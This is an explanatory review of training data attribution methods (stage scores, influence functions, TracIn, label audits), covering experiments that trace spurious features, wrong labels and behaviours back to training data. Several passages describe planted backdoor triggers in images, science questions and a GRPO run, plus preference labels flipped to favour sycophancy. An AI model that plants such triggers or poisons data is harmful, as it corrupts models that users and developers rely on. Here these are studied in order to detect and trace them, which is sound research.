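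The test with wrong labels used 100 batches of 100 images. The researchers changed every label in five consecutive batches to the next digit, and the affected steps had negative scores. In a third test, they trained a network on upright digits, then on digits rotated by 45 degrees, and finally on digits rotated by 90 degrees. Each stage had its highest score on test images with the same rotation. The 45-degree stage also helped moderately with the other two kinds of image, while the 90-degree stage hardly helped with upright digits.

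They then retrained the networks without the stage in question and compared the real effects with the estimates. Across test images, the correlation averaged 0.946 for AA-Score and 0.942 for DVEmb. For the mislabelled batches alone, the figures were 0.949 and 0.950. Accounting for momentum and weight decay made almost no difference on this easy task.

### Tests on portraits, comments and X-rays

The harder tests used three stages with different data:

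- A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet learned to recognise blond hair in CelebA, from a new set of 1,000 portraits in each stage.
- Gemma-3, a pretrained language model, learned to detect toxic comments in CivilComments. The stages focused on comments about Christians, Black people and men, in that order.
- A pretrained image classifier learned to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, from 1,000 images each from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

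The table shows the correlation between estimated and real effects across test examples.

| Data | Method | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | DVEmb | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| CelebA | AA-Score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | DVEmb | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| CivilComments | AA-Score | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | DVEmb | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays | AA-Score | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

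AA-Score did better in eight of the nine comparisons, with the largest gain in the last stage on CelebA. The X-ray task was easier than it looks because Zhang and colleagues trained only the network's final layer, so two runs could not end up in separate minima of the loss. Even so, the correlation for the last X-ray stage was only 0.68 to 0.81, depending on which country the test images came from.

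These correlations measure how well the score predicts which test examples a stage helped most. They don't measure whether the estimates are the right size or rank the stages correctly, and someone deciding which stage to blame needs the correct ranking. Suppose a stage's real effects on three images are 1, 2 and 3, and its scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The correlation is perfect, although every score is a tenth of the real effect. Another stage with a real effect of 0.5 on each image, estimated correctly, would then seem more important than the first.

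### Finding the stages that taught a spurious feature

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the score could locate the source of a spurious correlation. They trained a classifier on 4,000 CelebA portraits to recognise blond hair, which is correlated with gender in these data, and divided training into ten stages. They scored each stage by how much it helped the classifier's output match the person's gender instead of their hair colour. The test set had 100 portraits for each combination of gender and hair colour, so the two were uncorrelated there.

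Retraining without the two top-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. The label's typical probability (the geometric mean) fell by about 11% in the first case and rose by about 9% in the second. The result was similar on CivilComments, where the spurious feature was mentions of Christians. Eight stages had positive scores and two had negative ones. Skipping the top three lowered the likelihood of the spurious label, and skipping the two negative ones raised it.

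The score therefore predicted the direction of the change in all four cases. It is less clear that the models came to rely less on the spurious feature. Skipping two of ten stages removes about a fifth of the training, and a model with less training may be less confident in all its predictions. Zhang and colleagues did not compare this with skipping two stages at random or report worst-group accuracy. The rise after skipping the lowest-scoring stage is better evidence, since less training alone would probably not strengthen the link with gender.

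The ten stages were also consecutive parts of one ordinary run, so their portraits were probably similar. A stage may have scored highly because of its timing rather than worse data, since networks often learn spurious features early. Zhang and colleagues credit the method with removing spurious correlations in their conference abstract, but in the final paper they present it more cautiously, as a way to find stages worth investigating.

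In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on web text and four kinds of arithmetic data, then repeated part of the training without one kind at a time. The model solved none of the 200 test problems when they removed worked examples, 139 when they removed arithmetic written as computer code, and 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The random comparison shows that most of the loss from removing the arithmetic code came from having less data of any kind.

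Stage scores also work best when the harmful data are concentrated. Zhang and colleagues planted a trigger in some training images to make the model give a chosen label whenever it appeared. The scores clearly separated harmful batches from harmless ones when certain batches contained only altered images, but not when every batch contained a mixture of altered and unaltered images. Wrong labels spread evenly through a dataset would probably be just as hard to locate this way, and tracing them requires scores for individual examples.

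### What adding up the steps leaves out

A stage's score is the sum of its steps' scores, but the effect of skipping several steps together generally differs from the sum of the effects of skipping each one alone. The one-parameter model shows how large the gap can be. Let the loss be θ²/2, which has curvature 1 and its minimum at zero, and let θ be the measure of performance. Starting from θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps bring θ down to 0.35. If these ten steps form one stage and are all of training, skipping the stage leaves θ at 1, so the stage's real effect is −0.65.

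The first step moves θ by −0.1, and the nine later steps shrink this difference to −0.039. The second step moves θ by −0.09, and the eight later steps shrink this to −0.039 as well. Each of the ten steps contributes −0.039, so the total score is −0.39, or 60% of the real effect.

The score is too small because each step's contribution is calculated as if the other nine steps still took place. Those nine compensate for most of the loss when one step is removed, but no steps remain to compensate when the whole stage is removed. The gap between the score and the real effect widens as the stage gets longer. For a stage of twenty steps, the real effect is −0.88 and the score is −0.27. Real stages can contain thousands of steps, although their gradients usually overlap less than in this example.

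A more exact derivative would not close the gap. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates how a tiny change in the weight of each training example affects a model's output through the whole training run. The method also covers Adam, if training responds smoothly to such changes. But in the one-parameter model, the exact derivative with respect to the stage's weight is also −0.39. The method predicted the results of removing a random 1% of the training data almost perfectly, but skipping a whole stage is a much larger change. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the same weakness in standard estimates for groups of examples, which add up individual effects and so miss the interactions between them.

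Even the real effects of individual stages don't add up to their combined effect. If the one-parameter model trains for two stages of ten steps each, skipping either one changes the final θ by 0.23, but skipping both changes it by 0.88. Percentages of blame calculated from these individual effects would therefore be misleading.

### Why early stages are the hardest to judge

The method treats each later update as a linear function of the difference between the two runs, which is accurate only while that difference is small. An early stage leaves more time for the difference to grow. Zhang and colleagues give this upper bound on the error:

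|τ_S − τ̂_S| ≤ ½ L_γ D_S² e^{2ηΛ(K − min S)}

τ̂_S is the estimate, D_S is the combined size of the stage's updates, and η is the highest learning rate. Λ limits how fast training can amplify a difference, and K − min S is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. L_γ depends on how quickly the curvature and the performance measure change, and grows with the number of remaining steps. With η = 0.01 and Λ = 1, the exponential factor is about 7 when 100 steps remain and about 485 million when 1,000 remain.

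However, the proof covers a different estimate from the one in the experiments. The proof's estimate adds up the stage's updates as they happened, then carries the total through the steps that follow the stage. In the one-parameter model this gives −0.65, which is exactly right. The bound on the error is zero in that model because the curvature is constant and performance is a linear function of θ. The summed score is still wrong by 0.26, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the accuracy of AA-Score. The proof's estimate might suit long stages better, but the experiments don't test it.

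The bound also describes the worst case, and real training can be much more stable. Wang and colleagues derive a bound for their own method that doesn't grow with the length of training, provided the learning rate is low enough and falls over time. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured stability by making two copies of a network, slightly changing one and training both on the same batches. Changing a single weight at the start reliably led to a different final network. The same kind of change had much less effect after the first 0.5% of training, and the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially. Fine-tuning was usually more stable than training from scratch, although longer pretraining made some language models less stable when fine-tuned.

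Estimates for whole runs have nevertheless failed in practice. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters over 30,518 steps. The calculated derivatives grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, until 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth prevented this, but the predictions then correlated with the results of retraining at only 0.17 to 0.22, which is close to chance. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 for periods of 100 steps from a saved checkpoint of a larger model. These tests measured the effect of removing small blocks of data, but scoring a stage also requires tracing changes through the same long chain of updates.

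### The optimiser and the training record

AA-Score assumes SGD with momentum, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW also divides each parameter's update by a running measure of its recent gradients, so skipping one step changes the size of later updates in a way that the matrix M_k doesn't describe.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much assuming the wrong optimiser affects estimates of a training example's effect. They removed one example from one update, finished the training, and compared the real effects with estimates that assumed either plain SGD or AdamW. The table shows the rank correlations between the real and estimated effects for two language models trained with AdamW.

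| Model | Learning rate | Estimate assumes SGD | Estimate assumes AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The right assumption roughly doubled the correlation in most rows, and lower learning rates also helped. At the higher learning rate, even the matching formula gave poor estimates for Llama. AA-Score should be more accurate than the plain-SGD estimate because of how it treats momentum, but its good results on CivilComments may not carry over to a language model trained with AdamW.

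AA-Score also needs a complete record of training, including the gradients and the optimiser's state at every step. Most developers save only occasional checkpoints, and reconstructing the missing steps would introduce further error. For a model with p parameters, the matrix M_k has 2p rows and 2p columns, so a network with one million parameters would need a matrix with four trillion entries. Zhang and colleagues avoid a matrix this large by treating each layer separately, which ignores the effects of layers on one another. Developers can also score only some parameters, such as those in a LoRA adapter.

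Zhang and colleagues ran their largest timing test on a language model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuning a LoRA adapter with 788,000. Each timing test covered a single stage of 20 steps, and correlations with retraining ranged from 0.76 to 0.99. They acknowledge that they do not yet know whether the method works for large models.

### Retraining from a checkpoint

Developers can avoid these approximations by loading the checkpoint from just before a stage, skipping that stage and running the later ones again. The result includes all the interactions between the stage's steps. They can also test the resulting model for worst-group accuracy or accuracy at a new hospital. AA-Score can't use accuracy as its measure because it needs a useful gradient, and accuracy changes only when a prediction flips.

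Retraining can also take less compute than scoring when there are few stages. If a run has N stages of equal length and a checkpoint before each, retraining once without each stage takes as much compute as (N − 1)/2 full runs, which is one run for three stages and 4.5 for ten. In the timing tests with 8,000 examples, recording and scoring added the equivalent of about 1.6 runs for the 410-million-parameter language model and 3.5 for ResNet-18. Scoring has a clear advantage when investigators want to compare hundreds of small blocks of steps, or when they can't repeat the training.

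For a large language model, the computation needed for this test depends heavily on which stage developers skip. To test the effect of SFT, they only have to repeat preference training and reinforcement learning, which use far less computation than pretraining. Testing one part of pretraining takes much more computation, because they have to run the rest of pretraining afterwards.

It also matters how the training is skipped. In the formal definition, momentum carries over from before the skipped stage. But when Zhang and colleagues skipped a whole stage, they reset the momentum and the learning-rate schedule, as developers often do when each stage is a separate training job. For the mislabelled digits, they skipped only the five steps concerned within a single run.

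Chance can also make two runs differ. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish between a stage's effect on one particular model and its average effect on models trained the same way. To measure the effect on one model, developers keep the order of the data and every other random choice the same. To measure the average effect, they have to train several times with the stage and several times without it, because a single pair of runs may not be representative. In the arithmetic experiments, rankings of small blocks of data from one run were almost useless for another (correlations of at most 0.09), although the kinds of data with the strongest effects stayed the same.

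### Skipping a stage and replacing its data

Skipping a stage removes its good data, its bad data and its training time together. Suppose a classifier is 60% accurate without a stage and 80% accurate with it, but would have reached 88% if all the stage's labels had been right. The stage's effect is +20 percentage points, even though its wrong labels lowered accuracy by 8 points. A positive effect therefore doesn't show that a stage's data were sound.

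Without pretraining, a fine-tuned language model could hardly write a sentence, so almost everything it does, including its mistakes, counts as an effect of pretraining. To find out whether the model learned a spurious feature from particular web pages, developers would have to replace those pages with others and keep the amount of training the same. To test a fine-tuning stage, they could train for the same number of steps on balanced or relabelled data.

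According to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025), the influence of one example on another can change from helpful to harmful as a model develops. Data that did harm might therefore be useful if its stage were moved earlier or later.

### Why a score is not proof of fault

Even an accurate score measures only how a set of updates changed a model. Suppose one company pretrains a model, a second labels medical images and a third fine-tunes the model on them. If the labels are wrong, the fine-tuning stage gets the bad score, although the third company may have had good reason to trust the labels. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating scores as definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage can reflect many earlier decisions about data, labelling and infrastructure. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes this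 as the problem of "many hands", in which several people contribute to an outcome and it is hard to say who is responsible.

The company that holds the training record also has an advantage in any dispute, because it can choose where one stage ends and the next begins, or publish only the results that favour it. An outside investigator would need the full record, or at least the checkpoints and data, to check the company's figures.

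*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* separates who is to blame for a harm from who must pay compensation, and argues that neither answer settles the other. A stage score can help investigators assign blame by showing them which stage to examine, but they would still have to establish what the people responsible for that stage knew and whether they could reasonably have acted differently. A company might owe compensation under a contract or a law even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

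## Tracing a failure to individual training examples

A stage can contain millions of examples, and often only some of them do harm. The direct way to find these is to retrain the model without each example in turn and compare the results, but this would take 50,000 training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Researchers therefore estimate each example's effect from gradients. Most of their methods are related to either influence functions or TracIn, which measure different things.

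### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the finished model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the idea from statistics. Let θ be the parameters that minimise the average loss L over n training examples, and let H be the Hessian of that average. Removing the training example z changes the parameters by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z), so it changes the loss on a test example z′ by about

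(1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means that z was helping the model with z′.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and a loss of (θ − z)²/2 for each training value z. Nine of the ten training values are 1 and the other is 11, so the best θ is their average, 2. H is 1, and the gradient for the value 11 is 2 − 11 = −9. The formula predicts that removing this value would lower θ by 0.9, to 1.1. Retraining without it would give 1.0, the average of the other nine.

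The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits that met these conditions. Neural networks rarely meet them, and H may then have no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) therefore uses an interpretation from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), in which the estimate describes a small further adjustment to the trained network. This adjustment changes the loss on z, with a penalty for moving far from the current parameters and predictions. The result may differ from that of training a network from scratch without z.

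### TracIn

TracIn measures what an example did during the training that took place. Other methods ask what would happen if the training set changed, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up the changes in the loss on z′ whenever training used z. A small step on z with learning rate η lowers the loss on z′ by about η∇L(z)·∇L(z′). Repeating this calculation for every step would take too long, so they use k saved checkpoints with parameters θ₁ to θ_k:

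TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ)·∇L(z′, θᵢ).

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and there are two checkpoints. At the first, the gradients for z and z′ are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Their dot product is 3, which adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 to the total. At the second, the gradients are (1, −1) and (0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, which adds 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05. The total is 0.25, so training on z lowered the loss on z′ overall.

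Influence functions and TracIn can disagree even when both are accurate. If a dataset contains the same mislabelled photograph twice, removing one copy may change almost nothing because the other remains, so influence functions can give each copy a low score. TracIn can still give both copies a high score because training on each of them changed the model.

Pruthi and colleagues look for wrong labels by calculating each example's self-influence, which is its influence on its own loss. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because few other examples help the model to fit their labels. To compare TracIn with influence functions, they mislabelled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and used only the network's last layer. The 20% of images with the highest self-influence included more than 80% of the wrong labels under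 TracIn, but less than 50% under influence functions. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) uses self-influence to find minority examples, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that a label is wrong.

### Removing examples that harm a minority group

A better way to separate helpful minority examples from harmful ones is to measure their effect on other members of the minority group. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh et al., 2024) does this with D3M. This method uses TRAK, a relative of influence functions that works with compressed gradients and averages its estimates over many trained models (100 here).

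For training example i, let τ(g)ᵢ be the estimated effect on the model's performance on validation examples from group g, and let ℓ_g be the model's loss on that group. D3M gives the example a score of

Aᵢ = Σ_g e^(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g e^(ℓ_g)

and removes it if the score is negative. With losses of 1.0 and 0.2, for example, the two groups get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. An example that helps the easier group by 0.02 and harms the harder one by 0.02 scores −0.0076, so D3M removes it.

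The table shows worst-group accuracy. D3M, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining use group labels for the validation data. Auto-D3M uses no group labels and instead looks for validation examples whose predictions depend on unusual sets of training examples.

| Task | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Last-layer retraining | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old (CelebA) | 56.7% | 61.0% | 70.4% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
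| Blond hair (CelebA) | 45.9% | 81.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 63.6% | 89.0% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | 67.2% | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

In the age task, old men and young women made up 40,000 of the 50,000 training portraits. Balancing the groups would have required discarding 30,000 portraits, but D3M removed only about 10,000 and improved worst-group accuracy by 18.9 points. Removing random portraits, even from the majority group alone, worked less well.

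Many of the portraits with the worst scores had wrong labels. For instance, some people labelled as young with grey hair were in fact platinum blond. Removing five such subgroups raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, so wrong labels probably caused part of what looked like a purely spurious correlation. On the sentence task, the researchers chose the hidden groups for Auto-D3M by inspection, so the result was not fully automatic.

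### Finding and counting wrong labels

Once a model has memorised a wrong label, its loss and gradient on that example are close to zero, much like those for a correct label. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, avoid this problem by ignoring the gradient's size. Their label-swap audit needs only the trained model and its labelled training data. For an example with gradient g, it calculates the share of the gradient that falls on each parameter:

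q = |g| / Σ|g|.

If memorisation shrinks the gradient from (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) to (0.006, −0.003, 0.001), q is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) both before and after. The audit compares q with the average pattern for each class, relabels the example as the most similar other class and calculates q again. It flags the example if the new label fits better. For example, a cat labelled "dog" has a pattern unlike the dogs' pattern, and changing its label to "cat" makes its pattern resemble that of the other cats.

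Li, Fan and colleagues tested the audit in 22 image settings after the models had fitted nearly all their wrong labels. The chance that a wrong label scored higher than a right one averaged 94.9%, compared with at most 89% for other methods that use only the finished model. TracIn's average of 93.5% was not significantly different, but it needed checkpoints from earlier in training. Developers who saved an early checkpoint may not need the audit, because on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10 the plain loss after two epochs reached 98.0%, compared with 96.5% for the audit of the finished model. The audit was much weaker on text, where it averaged 72.3%.

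The share of examples that the audit flags is also an estimate of the noise rate. This share equals ρR/P, where ρ is the true noise rate, R is the share of wrong labels that the audit flags, and P is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. With those noisy human labels, ρ was 39.4%, R was about 72% and P was about 97%, and the audit flagged 28.9% of examples. The estimate is a lower bound if R is smaller than P, as it usually was. But with 1,000 species and random errors, R was 97% and P was 91.6%, which would put the estimate about 6% above the true rate.

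The audit misses many of the errors people are likely to make, such as confusing related classes. In a dataset with 100 classes, it found only 28% of the wrong labels that named a related class, compared with 54% of those that named an unrelated one. Even so, retraining without the flagged images raised test accuracy by 11.5 points on average, while removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction.

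### Harmful pretraining data and biased preferences

Attribution can also show which data help or harm a model in a new domain. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) found that removing harmful ImageNet examples from pretraining improved accuracy on a variety of later tasks. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) estimates that some programming examples helped a language model with mathematics and some mathematics examples helped it with programming.

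Influence functions can help find preference pairs that teach a reward model to favour the wrong feature. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed some labels among 15,000 pairs to favour longer or more sycophantic responses. Influence functions found these pairs better than GPT-4o did. In the original data, human reviewers judged that 47 of 100 pairs flagged by the method had the wrong label. The method needs validation pairs chosen for each bias, such as pairs in which the better response is short, so developers must already suspect the bias.

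### Comparison with simpler methods

Simple methods often do as well as attribution methods in language models. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on several practical tasks. The table shows results for models with 8 billion parameters, except for pretraining, where the model had 1 billion. Gradient similarity is a simple attribution method, while activation similarity compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

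| Task and measure | Gradient similarity | Activation similarity | Another simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining text (average accuracy afterwards) | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.6% (classifier of educational value) |
| Choosing fine-tuning data (accuracy on general knowledge) | 58.4% | 61.2% | 60.2% (random choice) |
| Finding unsafe examples (average precision) | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.83 (safety classifier) |
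| The same, with safe refusals added | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.82 (safety classifier) |
| Tracing a fact to its source (share of sources in the top 50) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.31 (word overlap) |

Adding refusals of unsafe requests made the task harder because the refusals resemble unsafe examples in style. For fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training text, such as Microsoft with Google, so that matching words would not reveal the source. Gradient similarity then clearly outperformed activation similarity in a smaller model (0.49 against 0.38), but not in the larger one.

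*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also found influence functions less accurate than activation similarity on three benchmarks. It counted a training example as correct if it belonged to the same class as the test example. This criterion favours similarity, and a match is weak evidence that the training example caused the model's output.

### Choosing what to measure

An attribution score depends on how the investigator measures the behaviour. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues mislabelled 20% of CIFAR-10 and tried to find the wrong labels by estimating each training example's effect on a clean set of images. They measured that effect in three ways, and the table shows the average precision of each. Random guessing scores about 0.20.

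| Measure of behaviour | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the clean images | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Score for the right class | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Lead of the right class over its strongest rival | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Retraining without the 10% of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful raised test accuracy by 3.2 points when TracIn used the score for the right class, but by only 1.1 points when it used the loss.

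The best measure also changed with the kind of error. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some with wrong answers and others with explanations that belonged to different questions. Measures based on the answer found the wrong answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for the loss on the explanation. For mismatched explanations, gradient similarity scored 0.60 when it used the explanation loss and 0.24 when it used the answer's lead over the alternatives. An investigator who measures only the final answer could therefore miss the examples that damaged the model's reasoning.

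### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes attribution harder because the model generates its own training examples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested several attribution methods on a behaviour with a known cause. A small language model was first given ten demonstrations in which the invented word "frobnitz" led to the reply "QZXBT". During early GRPO training, a random half of the model's answers could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". The methods had to identify the answers that received the bonus.

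Each method ranked the training answers. The table gives the share of each method's top N answers that had received the bonus, where N is the total number of answers that received it.

| | Run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method that looked for the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Ranking by gradient size alone uses no information about the behaviour, yet it scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs. GRPO learns only from differences in reward, and the bonus created more of these differences, which led to larger gradients. Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, every method scored close to chance. All answers in a step shared one gradient in this test, so no method could distinguish between them.

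Nautiyal then generated new answers from saved checkpoints and calculated a separate gradient for each. The probability the model assigned to an answer predicted whether it contained "QZXBT" at least as well as any gradient method did. After correcting for this probability, gradient direction ranked an answer with the word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs. With a fresh set of answers from run 1, that run's figure fell from 62% to 53%, which was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

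Across runs, the gradient for the word "QZXBT" itself consistently pointed in a similar direction to a target built from real answers containing it. Scoring individual words may work better than scoring whole answers, although this experiment used only one invented word.

### Controls for a tracing claim

A planted cause lets investigators check whether a method finds the right examples, but it can make the task too easy. A text search for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the bonus answers. Success on such a test is weak evidence that a method can trace sycophancy, which has no fixed wording.

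The method should also beat a ranking by gradient size. TracIn passed this check when Li, Zhao and colleagues added a trigger to the science questions to make the model give wrong answers. Ranking by gradient size had an average precision of 0.12, close to the 0.11 for random guessing, while TracIn reached 0.87 when it used the score for the chosen answer. Removing the top 10% of examples in TracIn's ranking and retraining reduced the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

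Repeated runs are necessary because the behaviour itself can vary from run to run. With identical settings, Nautiyal's three models gave the planted reply to 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. A confidence interval from a single run leaves out this variation.

Finally, investigators should retrain the model once without the blamed examples and once without the same number of random examples. In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal found that removing the bonus answers lowered the rate of the planted reply by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing random answers had no effect. The bonus answers were therefore a real cause of the planted reply, even though the attribution methods could not reliably identify them.

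This check can also show that high scores do not predict the effect of removal. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of the SFT examples for four language models. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight did not reliably change how often the models declined unanswerable questions. Rewriting their responses did, and it worked better than rewriting the responses in randomly chosen examples. Rewriting high-scoring examples can therefore be a good way to change a model's behaviour even when there is little evidence that the original responses caused it.
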